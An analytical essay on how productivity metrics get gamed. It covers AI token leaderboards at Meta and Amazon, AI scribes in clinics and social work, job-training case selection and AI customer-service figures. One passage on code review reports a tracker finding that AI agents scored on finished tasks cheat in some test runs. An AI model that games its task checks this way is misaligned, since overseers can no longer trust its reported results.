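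The sales figure also rests on only eight branches, with a margin of error from about 1% to 13%. It held up when the researchers left out any one branch. But headquarters did not choose at random which branches would switch. Before the cut, employees in the branches that eventually switched averaged 88 queries a month, compared with 67 in those that never did. That gap is not statistically significant, but a test on 42 branches could easily miss a real difference. Use and sales had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch, which is more reassuring.

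The results fit the multitask model, but the study measures only the effect of lowering a requirement, so it does not show that the company was wrong to start with one. It also does not identify the best number. A requirement of 100 from the start might have brought in as many first-time users with less padding, or it might have left more people ignoring the tool.

### The token leaderboards

Similar padding appeared at Meta and Amazon without a fixed quota. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models, which tracked token use across more than 85,000 employees and gave top users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user accounted for 281 billion.

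That is about 108,000 tokens a second, or roughly a novel every second. Nobody reads that fast, so AI agents must have been doing nearly all of it unattended. The work could still have been useful, because agents reread the same files at each step and every rereading adds to the count. But The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, reported that the top users were producing throwaway work, which colleagues could see by looking up their prompts. It put Meta's total bill for the 30 days at $900 million at list prices, and perhaps $100 million or more after discounts. At the price Munis used for the top user, $5 per million tokens, the total would be $300 million. The estimates vary so much that people outside Meta can't put much weight on any of them.

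The leaderboard went offline in April 2026, two days after the technology news site The Information reported on it. Its makers left a notice blaming the shutdown on the sharing of its data outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had chosen to take it down, without a request from the company.

Amazon's leaderboard, Kirorank, ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Some staff gave AI agents pointless tasks to raise their rank, and Amazon paid for the computing. One employee admitted inflating their activity figure after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. According to Mediaweek, Amazon said that a group of employees had created the dashboard to raise awareness of AI, and that it was never meant to promote use for its own sake.

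Amazon withdrew Kirorank in May. 404 Media reports that the company's official explanation was that the leaderboard had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI, but several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, partly supported their suspicion. He told staff that the dashboard had created extra costs and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

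Amazon had told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews. Fortune (2026) recounts that several told the Financial Times they worried managers were watching it anyway. Staff can treat a count as a target even without a formal reward if they believe someone important is looking at it.

Amazon still uses these counts. In the October memo, Terkowitz calls them "deeply flawed" and warns that they could raise costs and complexity if managers turned them into targets. He also says they correlate well with the results that matter, and that people may reasonably consider them when thinking about their careers. But if Amazon's most productive teams took up AI early, token use and results would be correlated even if using extra tokens achieved nothing. George Baker identified this problem with relying on such correlations.

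Terkowitz's advice to managers, described in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), is better than his argument for the counts. He advises them to look at the lightest tenth of users to find out why they use so little, and at the heaviest tenth to check whether their output has risen to match. An engineer who finds that AI does not help with her work should explain why, and her explanation counts as "a finding, not a failing". A manager can use the counts this way to decide whom to talk to. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) notes that the memo leaves open whether they also enter formal reviews or promotion decisions. It also reports that Amazon has adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is harder to inflate than a token total, provided somebody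 checks whether the code is useful.

### Did token counts cost people their jobs?

Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in July 2026 over its decision to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. They allege that Meta chose whom to dismiss using dashboards of AI token use, records of keystrokes and computer activity, and performance rankings that software helped to produce. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, and they say their scores fell while they were away. Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*).

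If two engineers each use 30 million tokens per month at work, then over six months one who works throughout uses 180 million, while one who spends four of those months on maternity leave uses 60 million. Unless somebody adjusts the totals for leave, the second engineer looks reluctant to use AI.

In a sworn declaration, a Meta personnel director listed the criteria managers had used, including job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and skills. She said nobody had selected a plaintiff because of leave or disability. Judge William Orrick refused to halt the dismissals, finding that the case raised "serious questions" but that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). The parties had not yet exchanged evidence that could test Meta's account.

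Both accounts could be partly right. If managers considered AI use when rating performance, then used the ratings to choose whom to dismiss, people would have made every decision and the token count would still have affected the result. No public evidence so far establishes that this happened.

### More code, and somewhat more software

Counting what staff produce is better than counting how much AI they use. In software, a common measure is the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they are added.

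*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share later reverted (undone) did not rise. This is good evidence that a demanding output target can be met without a flood of obviously broken code, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much of what it wanted. A developer can split one change into two, and a team that finds a fault may fix it with another pull request, which adds to the count, instead of reverting the change. A constant share also means more reverts in total. A team that reverts 2% of its pull requests will undo four instead of two when its output rises from 100 to 200.

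A higher count of pull requests could crowd out judgment in code review. A senior engineer who spends ten hours a week reviewing 20 pull requests has half an hour for each. If the number doubles and her hours do not, she has 15 minutes, and may miss a design weakness that she would once have questioned. The weakness might cause no trouble for years, so it would not show up in the revert rate. AI agents scored on finished tasks also cheat, in 0.8% to 62.8% of test runs depending on the model, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

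Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with software releases and downloads. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, developers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release.

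That gap suggests that a company judging AI by coding activity would greatly overstate its gains, but it does not show that the extra code was unnecessary. Testing, review and deciding what to build still take people's time, so faster coding may have left more work waiting at those stages. Each release may also have contained more. Flat downloads do not prove that the software was no better, because downloads depend on what users want and how many programs they have time for. A 30% increase in releases is also a large gain by the standards of most office technology.

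The two findings are compatible, since pull requests come earlier in the process than releases. A company that wants to know what its AI tools achieve should therefore measure output as late in the process as it can. But if it rewarded teams for releases, they could raise their count by splitting one release into three.

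## Where the minutes saved by AI go, and what happens to care

In hospitals and social work, the gain from AI is mostly saved time, and somebody has to decide how to use it. A social worker who spends an hour less on paperwork could stay longer with a client, take on another case or go home on time. Her council could also use the savings to employ fewer social workers. Longer visits add to care directly. Taking on more cases or going home on time can help too, since people on a waiting list need somebody to take their case, and rested staff probably listen better.

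American hospitals faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when the government changed how it paid them and made shorter stays profitable.

### Shorter stays after 1983

Until 1983, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, paid hospitals according to what each patient's treatment cost, so a longer stay brought in more money. From October 1983 it phased in a fixed price per admission, set mainly by diagnosis. If the price for a broken hip were $5,000, a hospital that spent $4,000 on the patient would keep $1,000, and one that spent $6,000 would lose $1,000. Doctors still decided when each patient could leave, but the hospital now kept the money saved by a shorter stay, so its managers had a reason to press doctors to discharge patients sooner.

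In October 1990 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) published a series of studies in which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined the change. Katherine Kahn and colleagues compared Medicare patients from 1981–82 and 1985–86, about 14,000 in all, who had heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a stroke or a broken hip. The average stay fell by 24%. Deaths in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%, but that overstates the improvement, because it leaves out patients who went home early and died there. The death rate within 30 days of admission, adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival, fell from 16.5% to 15.4%. The adjusted rate within 180 days barely changed, from 29.6% to 29.0%.

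In the same series, Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues studied patients' condition when they left hospital. The share of patients who went home unstable, meaning that they still had an important clinical problem such as new confusion or breathlessness, rose from 10% before the change to 15% after it. Of the patients who left unstable, 16% died within 90 days, compared with 10% of the others.

So for every 1,000 patients who went home, 50 more left in an unstable condition. If instability caused the whole gap in deaths between stable and unstable patients, that would mean about three extra deaths per 1,000, though the true number is probably lower because unstable patients were sicker to begin with. An increase of that size is easy to miss when treatment is improving, as it was in those years. Doctors who read a sample of the case records for RAND judged the care poor or very poor for 25%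 of patients in the first period and 12% in the second.

The studies had no comparison group of hospitals on the old system, so they can't show how far deaths would have fallen without the new one. They do show fairly clearly that hospitals kept the money from the days they cut and that most patients came to no measurable harm. But some patients went home too soon, and more of those admitted from home did not go straight back there, leaving nursing homes to finish their care. Neither problem would have shown up in the length of stay or the hospital death rate.

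### Half an extra visit a week

AI scribes save clinicians time, and American researchers have tracked where some of it goes. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren et al., 2026) followed 1,809 clinicians at five academic health systems who received a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025, along with 6,772 colleagues who did not. Its figures come from the logs of the electronic records system, so they don't depend on anyone's estimate of time saved.

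Clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of scheduled appointments, a cut of about 10%. Some summaries wrongly give this as 16 minutes per visit. At that rate, a clinician who saw more than ten patients in eight hours would have saved more than the roughly 161 minutes these clinicians had been spending on notes. Clinicians with a scribe also saw 0.49 more patients a week, a rise of 1.7%. The time they spent working in the records outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, too little to distinguish from no change.

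Suppose a clinician has two eight-hour clinic days a week and sees 28 patients for half an hour each. At these averages, the scribe saves her 32 minutes of note-writing a week. Total time in the records system fell by only 13.4 minutes per eight hours, or about 27 minutes a week, so about five of the 32 minutes go to other work in the system, such as answering patients' messages. She also fits in half an extra visit a week, which takes 15 minutes. That leaves 12 minutes, some of which may let her finish slightly earlier. If she gave all 12 to her patients, each would get about 26 more seconds.

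Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure what clinicians did with the saved time, so the last 12 minutes are a remainder whose use is unknown. But their results by specialty show that saving time doesn't automatically lead to more visits. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes per eight hours, but their visits did not rise significantly. Medical specialists saved only 12.5 minutes but saw 0.67 more patients a week.

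One likely reason is that a clinic cannot fit an appointment into a few minutes scattered across a day. Shand and Morris, who are evaluating scribes for the NHS, point out in *Ambient voice technology in health care* (2026) that saving two minutes per consultation may make a doctor less rushed without creating a slot for anyone else. They call the result "breathing space". It may also matter that none of the five American health systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, and that at four of them clinicians had chosen to have one. The most reliable estimates cover only the first five months.

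At one of the five, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), researchers also studied what physicians billed. UCSF reports that those with a scribe billed 5.8% more "relative value units" a week, the units in which American insurers measure a physician's work, while seeing 2.8% more patients. That is almost 3% more units per patient. They may have done more for each patient, or their fuller notes may have justified a higher-priced code for the same visit. The lead author, A Jay Holmgren, says the question is still open. If the notes explain the increase, this productivity measure rose partly because physicians billed more for the same care.

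### Less exhausted, even without a saving

A randomised trial gives better evidence than these comparisons because its groups should be alike at the start. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to neither for two months from November 2024. Physicians with the scribe Nabla cut their writing time by 9.5% relative to the group without one. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut theirs by 1.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both groups used the software in about a third of their visits, so the trial probably understates how much time a scribe can save someone who uses it in every visit.

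The physicians with DAX still scored 0.32 lower than the control group on a work exhaustion scale from 0 to 4, and they also reported less stress and a lighter mental load. The results for Nabla were similar but slightly weaker. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so their expectations may have influenced their answers, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm the finding. Physicians using either scribe also reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes.

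Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) found a larger change in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which surveyed 263 clinicians in six American health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and clinicians' rating of how well they could give patients undivided attention rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of 10. The study had no comparison group, four in ten participants did not complete both surveys, and the scribe's maker sent out most of the questionnaires. An earlier review, *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025), found only six usable studies up to 2024 and no overall change in burnout.

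If the relief is real, saved time is probably not the main cause. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the reductions in writing time are unlikely to fully explain it. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than listening, remembering and typing at once. A hospital that judged DAX by minutes saved would have cancelled it, and its physicians would have lost any relief it gave them.

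### Three minutes per appointment in the NHS

The NHS evaluation is more informative about patients, because observers sat in the room. NHS England paid for it, and GOSH DRIVE, an innovation unit at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, ran it. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 2,095 appointments with 104 clinicians at five sites, first without a scribe and then with one made by Tortus. The observers timed direct care, which they defined as time a clinician spent talking to, listening to or examining the patient without doing anything else.

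The median share of the appointment spent on direct care rose from 70.0% to 86.5%. The evaluators present this as a 23.5% increase in direct care, but the median appointment also became about 8% shorter. Multiplying the medians suggests that the minutes of direct care rose by roughly 14%.

| Part of the appointment | Without scribe | With scribe | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct care | 12.9 minutes | 14.6 minutes | +1.7 |
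| Typing, reading and other tasks | 5.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes | −3.2 |
| Whole appointment | 18.4 minutes | 16.9 minutes | −1.5 |

The AI scribe freed about three minutes per appointment. A little over half of that time went to patients, and the rest made the appointment shorter. Time with the clinician's full attention rose by about 13%, which is still a good result. Clinicians were also more likely to agree that they had enough time with each patient, even though appointments were shorter.

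Patients' overall satisfaction did not change significantly, but it was already high before clinicians used the scribe, which left little room for improvement, and only about three in ten people completed a survey. Parents and carers compared their visits more favourably with previous ones when the clinician had a scribe. One patient liked having a doctor who was not "tapping away at the computer". Another said they made "fewer irrelevant asides" because of the recording, which hardly matters in a blood pressure check but might in a social care assessment.

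The evaluation's timings excluded what clinicians did after the patient had left, which is when many of them correct the draft. GOSH DRIVE did not score the quality of the notes, because assessors in an earlier phase had disagreed too much for their scores to be useful. Clinicians were about as satisfied with the accuracy of the notes as before. The study had no comparison group, and none of its four hypotheses concerned patients' health.

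The evaluation's savings estimate has a different weakness. In an emergency department, the scribe saved staff about 47 minutes of writing per shift. The economic analysis values the extra capacity across England at £658 million, assuming that doctors can use 80% of the saved time to see more patients. That leaves 20% for checking, rest and longer conversations combined. The saved time also does little for patients waiting for a bed on a ward. The UK government has promoted the interim results both as more time with patients and as more patients seen in A&E.

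### When corrections use up the time

The time saving can disappear if the drafts are poor. For *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026), Cresswell, Rose and colleagues interviewed 45 people and watched 16 hours of clinics during a 2025 pilot in the English Midlands. Many clinicians said they made more eye contact and felt less distracted. But they spent time between appointments cutting irrelevant detail and adding what the software had missed, such as medication doses, and nobody reported a substantial time saving. No participant wanted a full roll-out of the system at that stage. It was an early version built into the records software, and clinicians who had used a separate scribe generally preferred that one.

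Some of the burden fell on whoever read the notes later. One GP said that reading back a previous consultation took five minutes, while their own brief notes would have taken 20 seconds. A GP who saves two minutes by not writing a note but needs five to read it at the next visit has lost three, and a measure of writing time would record only the two saved. Others doubted that the summaries would help them remember the patient, which matters for continuity of care. A related worry is that writing a note is part of thinking about a case.

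The scribe also changed how doctors spoke. They had to say their reasoning aloud to get it into the notes, and one described becoming "a bit more robotic", as though there were a ghost in the room. Some thought explaining their reasoning aloud was good practice, since the patient heard it too.

### Social workers decide, for now

Social workers still control most of the time that AI tools save them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's February 2026 study drew on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, and covered 17 councils. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, presented the findings at a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, and transcribed in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Several could work close to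 normal hours for the first time in years. One used the time to message children and ask how school had gone, which was more than the law required.

In those accounts, both staff and clients benefited. Parker writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that most of the social workers felt free to decide how to use the time saved. One team leader thought this could change if managers raised caseloads or demanded quicker appointments.

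Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in the Scottish council area of Dumfries and Galloway, told the webinar that other areas had used the time freed by Magic Notes to give social workers more cases. He said he had been clear from the first day that in his area it was "not a cost saving exercise". His council had found that staff in children's services worked nine hours a week more than their contracts required. In a pilot in its adult protection team, Magic Notes saved up to nine hours a week.

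If children's services saved as much time, all of it could go into ending unpaid overtime. Children would then get no more hours with their social worker, though the social worker might be less tired. After a year of full use, Morgan plans to repeat the study of how staff spend their time, which should show whether time with families has gone up.

Checking AI drafts uses up part of the time saved. Parker reports that some social workers spent a few minutes correcting a draft and others spent hours. Interviewees told Bruff's team about wrong names, and about a record that focused on the weather or the family's pets when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. If such a record isn't corrected, a colleague who takes over the case might miss that point. One social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a long time rewriting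 it.

The interviewees were confident that they caught these errors in their own records, but some had seen them in other people's. The people who agreed to an interview may have been unusually careful, but it is at least as likely that everybody misses some errors. Social workers are responsible for the records, and BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the study's warning that they could face professional or legal consequences. Parker therefore argues that councils should protect the saved time for checking before they count any of it as an efficiency.

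Few councils would notice if checking got worse, because their evaluations concentrate on efficiency. Bruff attributes this to councils buying the tools because they are short of money and staff, so they need to show a saving. Some had run thorough evaluations that involved people with experience of care, and others had wanted to but could not afford it. Somerset Council's announced pilot results included a 46% cut in weekly administrative time and 65% faster submission of reports by staff.

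### Whether care has lost out so far

In clinics, AI scribes have probably not crowded out care. The NHS observers recorded more time with patients in each appointment, American clinicians took on very few extra visits, and staff in most of the studies felt better. The evidence that patients benefited is weaker, because it comes mainly from before-and-after comparisons and from clinicians' own opinions of how attentive they were.

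Social work is harder to judge. The favourable accounts come from people who use the tools, and there is little evidence from the people they visit. In a survey experiment by Meers and colleagues, 1,127 carers in England rated descriptions of a needs assessment. On many points, carers rated a process in which a social worker checked the AI's summary about as well as one with handwritten notes, and on some they rated it better. But they rated it worse on treating the client as a person and not just a case. Because the scenarios were written, these ratings show what people expect, not what happens. The most worrying evidence is still the much shorter conversations about people's needs in Swindon.

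The conditions in these studies also favoured care. Most of the staff had volunteered, few had to see more people in return, and the researchers followed them for months at most. Like the benefits officer on a fixed quota, the staff could use the freed time for whatever they thought worthwhile. The RAND researchers, by contrast, studied hospitals two to three years after payment began to change, when managers had had time to adapt. They found the harm because they checked patients' condition at discharge.

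None of these studies compared employers that let staff keep the saved time with employers that had already used it to leave posts empty or raise caseloads.

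## Closing easy cases and leaving hard ones

Staff who save time can also choose whom to spend it on. If managers count closed cases, staff can raise the count most easily through case selection, which means serving the people who will count as successes and avoiding or deferring the rest.

Suppose a job centre has room for ten people. It could take ten office workers who lost their jobs last month, each with an 80% chance of finding work alone and an 85% chance with help. Or it could take ten people who have been out of work for years, each with a 20% chance alone and a 50% chance with help. On average, 8.5 of the office workers would find work, but only 0.5 of those successes would be due to the centre's help. Five of the long-term unemployed would find work, three of them because of the help. The centre would record more successes by choosing the office workers, although its help would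 get six times as many extra people into work if it chose the long-term unemployed.

With different numbers, the people with the best prospects might also gain the most from help, and choosing them would be efficient, though perhaps unfair. Finding out whether they do requires knowing what would have happened without the help, which a count of successes does not measure.

### Interviews at an employment agency

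The sociologist Peter Blau spent time in an American public employment agency in the late 1940s and described it in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). The agency's interviewers met people looking for work and matched them with openings that employers had reported.

At first the agency counted only how many interviews each person held. An interviewer who spent an hour ringing employers for one client fell behind a colleague who saw four more people in that time, so the count discouraged the work that got people jobs. V. F. Ridgway used the case as an example of what goes wrong with a single measure in a 1956 article on the harmful effects of performance measures, which the accounting professor James Martin has summarised.

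A new manager then introduced eight indicators, including the number of clients an interviewer sent to employers, the number who got the job, and the share of interviews that ended in a job. Interviewers began to focus much more on placing people, which was the agency's purpose. But interviewing a client whom few employers would hire probably lowered an interviewer's share of interviews that ended in a job.

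The indicators also changed how interviewers treated each other. The agency expected interviewers to share openings so that anyone with a suitable client could fill them. Once managers could see each person's placements, some hid openings to keep them for their own clients.

Blau compared two sections of the agency. In one, where the supervisor relied heavily on the figures, the interviewers who competed hardest made the most placements. In the other, the supervisor gave the figures less weight, people cooperated more, and the section as a whole filled a larger share of its openings. If an interviewer kept an opening for a bookkeeper to herself, a colleague who was interviewing a bookkeeper could not fill it. The sections were small, and their members also differed in training and job security, so the supervisors may not explain the whole difference. But a manager who looked only at individual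 figures in the competitive section would have rewarded the people who were holding the section back.

### A training programme with a built-in check

The US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 gave researchers a rare chance to compare a programme's count of successes with its real effects. The Act funded more than 600 local centres, which offered poor people classroom courses, subsidised training at private firms and help with finding a job. The Department of Labor judged the centres mainly on how many trainees had a job when they left the programme, and at what wage. According to *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002), a successful centre in some states could add 20% to 30% to its regular budget. It could not spend this money on staff bonuses.

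The department knew about case selection and adjusted each centre's target for the local economy and the kinds of people it served. That removed some, but not all, of the reward for picking easy cases. A caseworker may see that one of two applicants with the same schooling and work record is much keener, and no adjustment based on records can account for that.

In an experiment in the late 1980s, 16 of the centres randomly chose which accepted applicants could join the programme and barred the others from it for 18 months. The study took seven years and cost more than $21 million by one estimate (Courty and Marschke, *Making Government Accountable*, 2003), which shows why the department did not measure every centre this way. Over 30 months the programme raised adults' earnings modestly and did nothing for young people who had left school, according to a Labor Department *Review of Recent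 Pilot, Demonstration, Research, and Evaluation Initiatives* (2003).

### Whom the centres chose

The evidence on selection is mixed. A study of Tennessee estimated that if eligible people had joined at random, the share who found jobs would have been 61.6% instead of 70.7%. But that comparison doesn't separate the centres' choices from people's own decisions about whether to apply. Researchers who followed each stage of the process at four of the experimental centres found that many of the least educated people had never heard of the programme. Even among applicants the centres had accepted, though, black people, people from poorer families and those without a high school diploma or recent work were less likely to end up enrolled.

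Caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, did the opposite and favoured the applicants with the lowest expected earnings, apparently because they wanted to help those most in need. This was one centre out of more than 600, but it shows that a target does not always override what staff care about, particularly when the reward goes to the organisation rather than to the staff themselves.

Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, concluded that performance management systems had encouraged selection of applicants but had not made training more effective. In *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* (2011), Smith, writing with Heckman and Heinrich, called the selection problem overstated. The two conclusions can be reconciled, because the later one accepts that centres tended to screen in people who were easier to place. It holds, however,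 that applicants' own choices and lack of information did more to determine who took part, and that selection reduced earnings only slightly.

In the experiment, the economists ranked the women in the programme and the women barred from it by their earnings over 18 months, then compared women of equal rank in the two groups. The bottom fifth earned nothing in either group. From there to the top tenth, the programme's effect was fairly constant at around $800. If training leaves people in roughly the same order of earnings, as this method assumes, then choosing women with good prospects over women with middling ones made little difference to the earnings gained from training, and any objection to a centre's choice would have to be about fairness.

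One result points the other way. Over 30 months, women who had been on welfare when they applied gained about $3,600, while the other women showed a loss of about $950, too small to distinguish from zero. Women on welfare were also less likely to find work quickly, so a centre that wanted a good employment rate had a reason to avoid the women it helped most. The researchers ran 16 such tests for women and found significant differences in four, some of which made no obvious sense, so this result is only suggestive.

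### How well the measure predicted real gains

The official measures could still have been useful if they had identified the people who benefited. To test this, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, divided the adults of each sex into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, race, schooling and training centre. They worked out the programme's real effect on each group by comparing people who could join with people who could not, and calculated how the group would have scored on the official measures. A good measure would give high scores to the groups that gained most.

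The measures were close to useless for predicting long-run gains. The economists made 32 comparisons, using four measures and four kinds of gain for each sex. In the comparison with the closest fit, the measure explained 12% of the variation between groups, but the link was negative, as groups of women who earned higher wages on leaving the programme had gained less in employment. The employment rate was a slightly better predictor for men, with weak evidence of a positive link in three comparisons out of eight. Measuring people three months after they left, which sounds more demanding, generally made the predictions worse.

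A possible reason is that good training often leads to more training. A woman who finishes a basic course and enrols at a community college has no job three months later, so she counts as a failure, although she may earn far more in five years.

The study's estimates for each group are imprecise and cover only people whom the centres accepted. The experiment also compared people with and without training, not centres with and without targets. If the targets had made staff work harder and raised everybody's gains by $100, this analysis would have missed it. It could also miss harm, for example if centres moved everyone from long courses to quick help with job applications. But of the six earlier studies the economists found on similar programmes, four reached much the same conclusion and two had mixed results. The more favourable of those two covered a single course for home health aides.

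### Choosing when to report

The evidence that centres manipulated the timing of their reports is stronger. Under the previous programme, a centre could keep an unemployed trainee on its books indefinitely, and some stayed there for two or three years after their last contact. The department therefore required centres to close a case within 90 days of the last service. Courty and Marschke found that if a trainee had a job when training ended, centres typically closed the case that day. Otherwise, they waited until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. If centres had reported on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been about 20% lower.

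Some of that delay could have been good practice, since people need time to find a job. But the centres' behaviour at the end of the year is harder to defend. Suppose a centre's target is 64%, and 65 of the 100 trainees whose cases it has closed have jobs. It also has five unemployed trainees waiting. If it closes their cases now, its rate falls to 61.9% and it loses its award, so it has a reason to hold them until next year. A centre at 75% can close the five cases without risking its award, and a centre at 50% has no award to lose. Centres behaved much as you would expect from these incentives.

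The centres that did this most also had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke's explanation is that timing the reports used up time that staff could have spent on training, and *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) concludes that the practice harmed the programme's real goal. But badly run centres might both manipulate their reports and train people poorly, without one causing the other. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke found that a measure's link with the real goal weakened once the measure was rewarded, as Goodhart's law predicts.

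In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment three months after trainees left. Courty and Marschke surveyed administrators at the experimental centres, and nine of the 11 who answered this part said that case managers had started following trainees through those three months. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and case managers pressed employers to keep people on until the measurement date. All the administrators said that they stopped contacting trainees after that, though a mother helped by childcare would still need it.

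Some centres helped people look for work but enrolled them only after they had found a job, so every one of them counted as a success.

### Contacts closed without a person

Companies that use AI for customer service often count the calls or chats closed without a person. Software tends to close the easy contacts and pass the rest to staff, so case selection can occur even when no one is trying to game the figure.

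Suppose a bank gets 100 calls. Sixty are simple requests, such as balance queries, that take staff 5 minutes each, and 40 are disputes or suspected frauds that take 20 minutes each, for a total of 1,100 minutes of work. A voice bot then handles 50 of the simple calls. That is half of all calls but only 250 minutes of work, or 23%. If the bank halved its staff because of the 50% figure, it would have 550 minutes of staff time for 850 minutes of work. The average call that reaches a person would also rise from 11 minutes to 17, and a manager who judged staff by calls per hour might conclude that they had become slower.

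Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, became the best-known example of a firm that went too far with AI. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month in early 2024, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive. The company said the assistant was doing the work of 700 people. Finextra reports that Klarna's workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as it stopped replacing people who left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reach 2,000.

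In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had led to lower quality. Klarna began a trial of remote human agents on flexible terms, but this was only a partial reversal. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, apart from hiring these freelance agents, the company still would not replace employees who left, and the assistant continued to handle two-thirds of inquiries. By early 2026 Klarna was saying that the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to the investment research firm Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

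Sacra also reports that Siemiatkowski plans to have people serve VIP customers while AI handles the easy questions. That would leave out ordinary customers with hard questions. A shopper disputing a £60 charge for shoes that never arrived may need a person more than a frequent customer who wants to change her address.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised to the staff. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the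 bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

Both sides could have been right about the calls, because the bot could have taken 2,000 a week while the total grew by more. But even the bank's figure looks too small to justify the decision. It works out to about nine calls a day for each of the 45 people. The bot had not replaced 45 full-time staff unless the average call took around 50 minutes or the jobs involved much besides answering calls.

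### When the software helps a person answer

AI can also raise the quality of customer service. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The tool suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work declined slightly.

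This study measures issues resolved per hour, which is better than calls handled per hour because a quick call that solves nothing does not raise it. NBER's *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI* reports that agents with the tool handled more calls per hour and resolved a larger share of them, so they did not get faster by giving up on customers. Most of the data come from 2020 and 2021, and today's models are far more capable. The small loss of quality among the best agents may have disappeared since then, or it may have grown if experts now accept suggestions more readily. An average across all agents would hide such a loss.

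### What a failed contact costs

Whether a tool saves time depends on how many people have to come back. Suppose a contact takes staff 12 minutes and 20% of contacts fail to solve the problem. If everyone with an unsolved problem tries again, and the chance of failure stays the same, 100 customers make 100 contacts, then 20 more, then 4 more, and so on, about 125 in all. At 12 minutes each, that is 1,500 minutes, or 15 for each problem solved. The general formula is:

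handling time ÷ (1 − failure rate)

An AI tool then cuts handling time to 8 minutes. The table shows what happens to the real cost at different failure rates.

| Arrangement | Failure rate | Contacts per solved problem | Staff minutes per solved problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool, 12 minutes | 20% | 1.25 | 15 |
| With the tool, 8 minutes | 20% | 1.25 | 10 |
| With the tool, 8 minutes | 35% | 1.54 | 12.3 |
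| With the tool, 8 minutes | 46.7% | 1.88 | 15 |
| With the tool, 8 minutes | 60% | 2.5 | 20 |

Handling time falls by a third in every row with the tool. At a 35% failure rate, the real saving in staff time is 18%, and at failure rates above about 47%, staff spend more time with the tool than without it.

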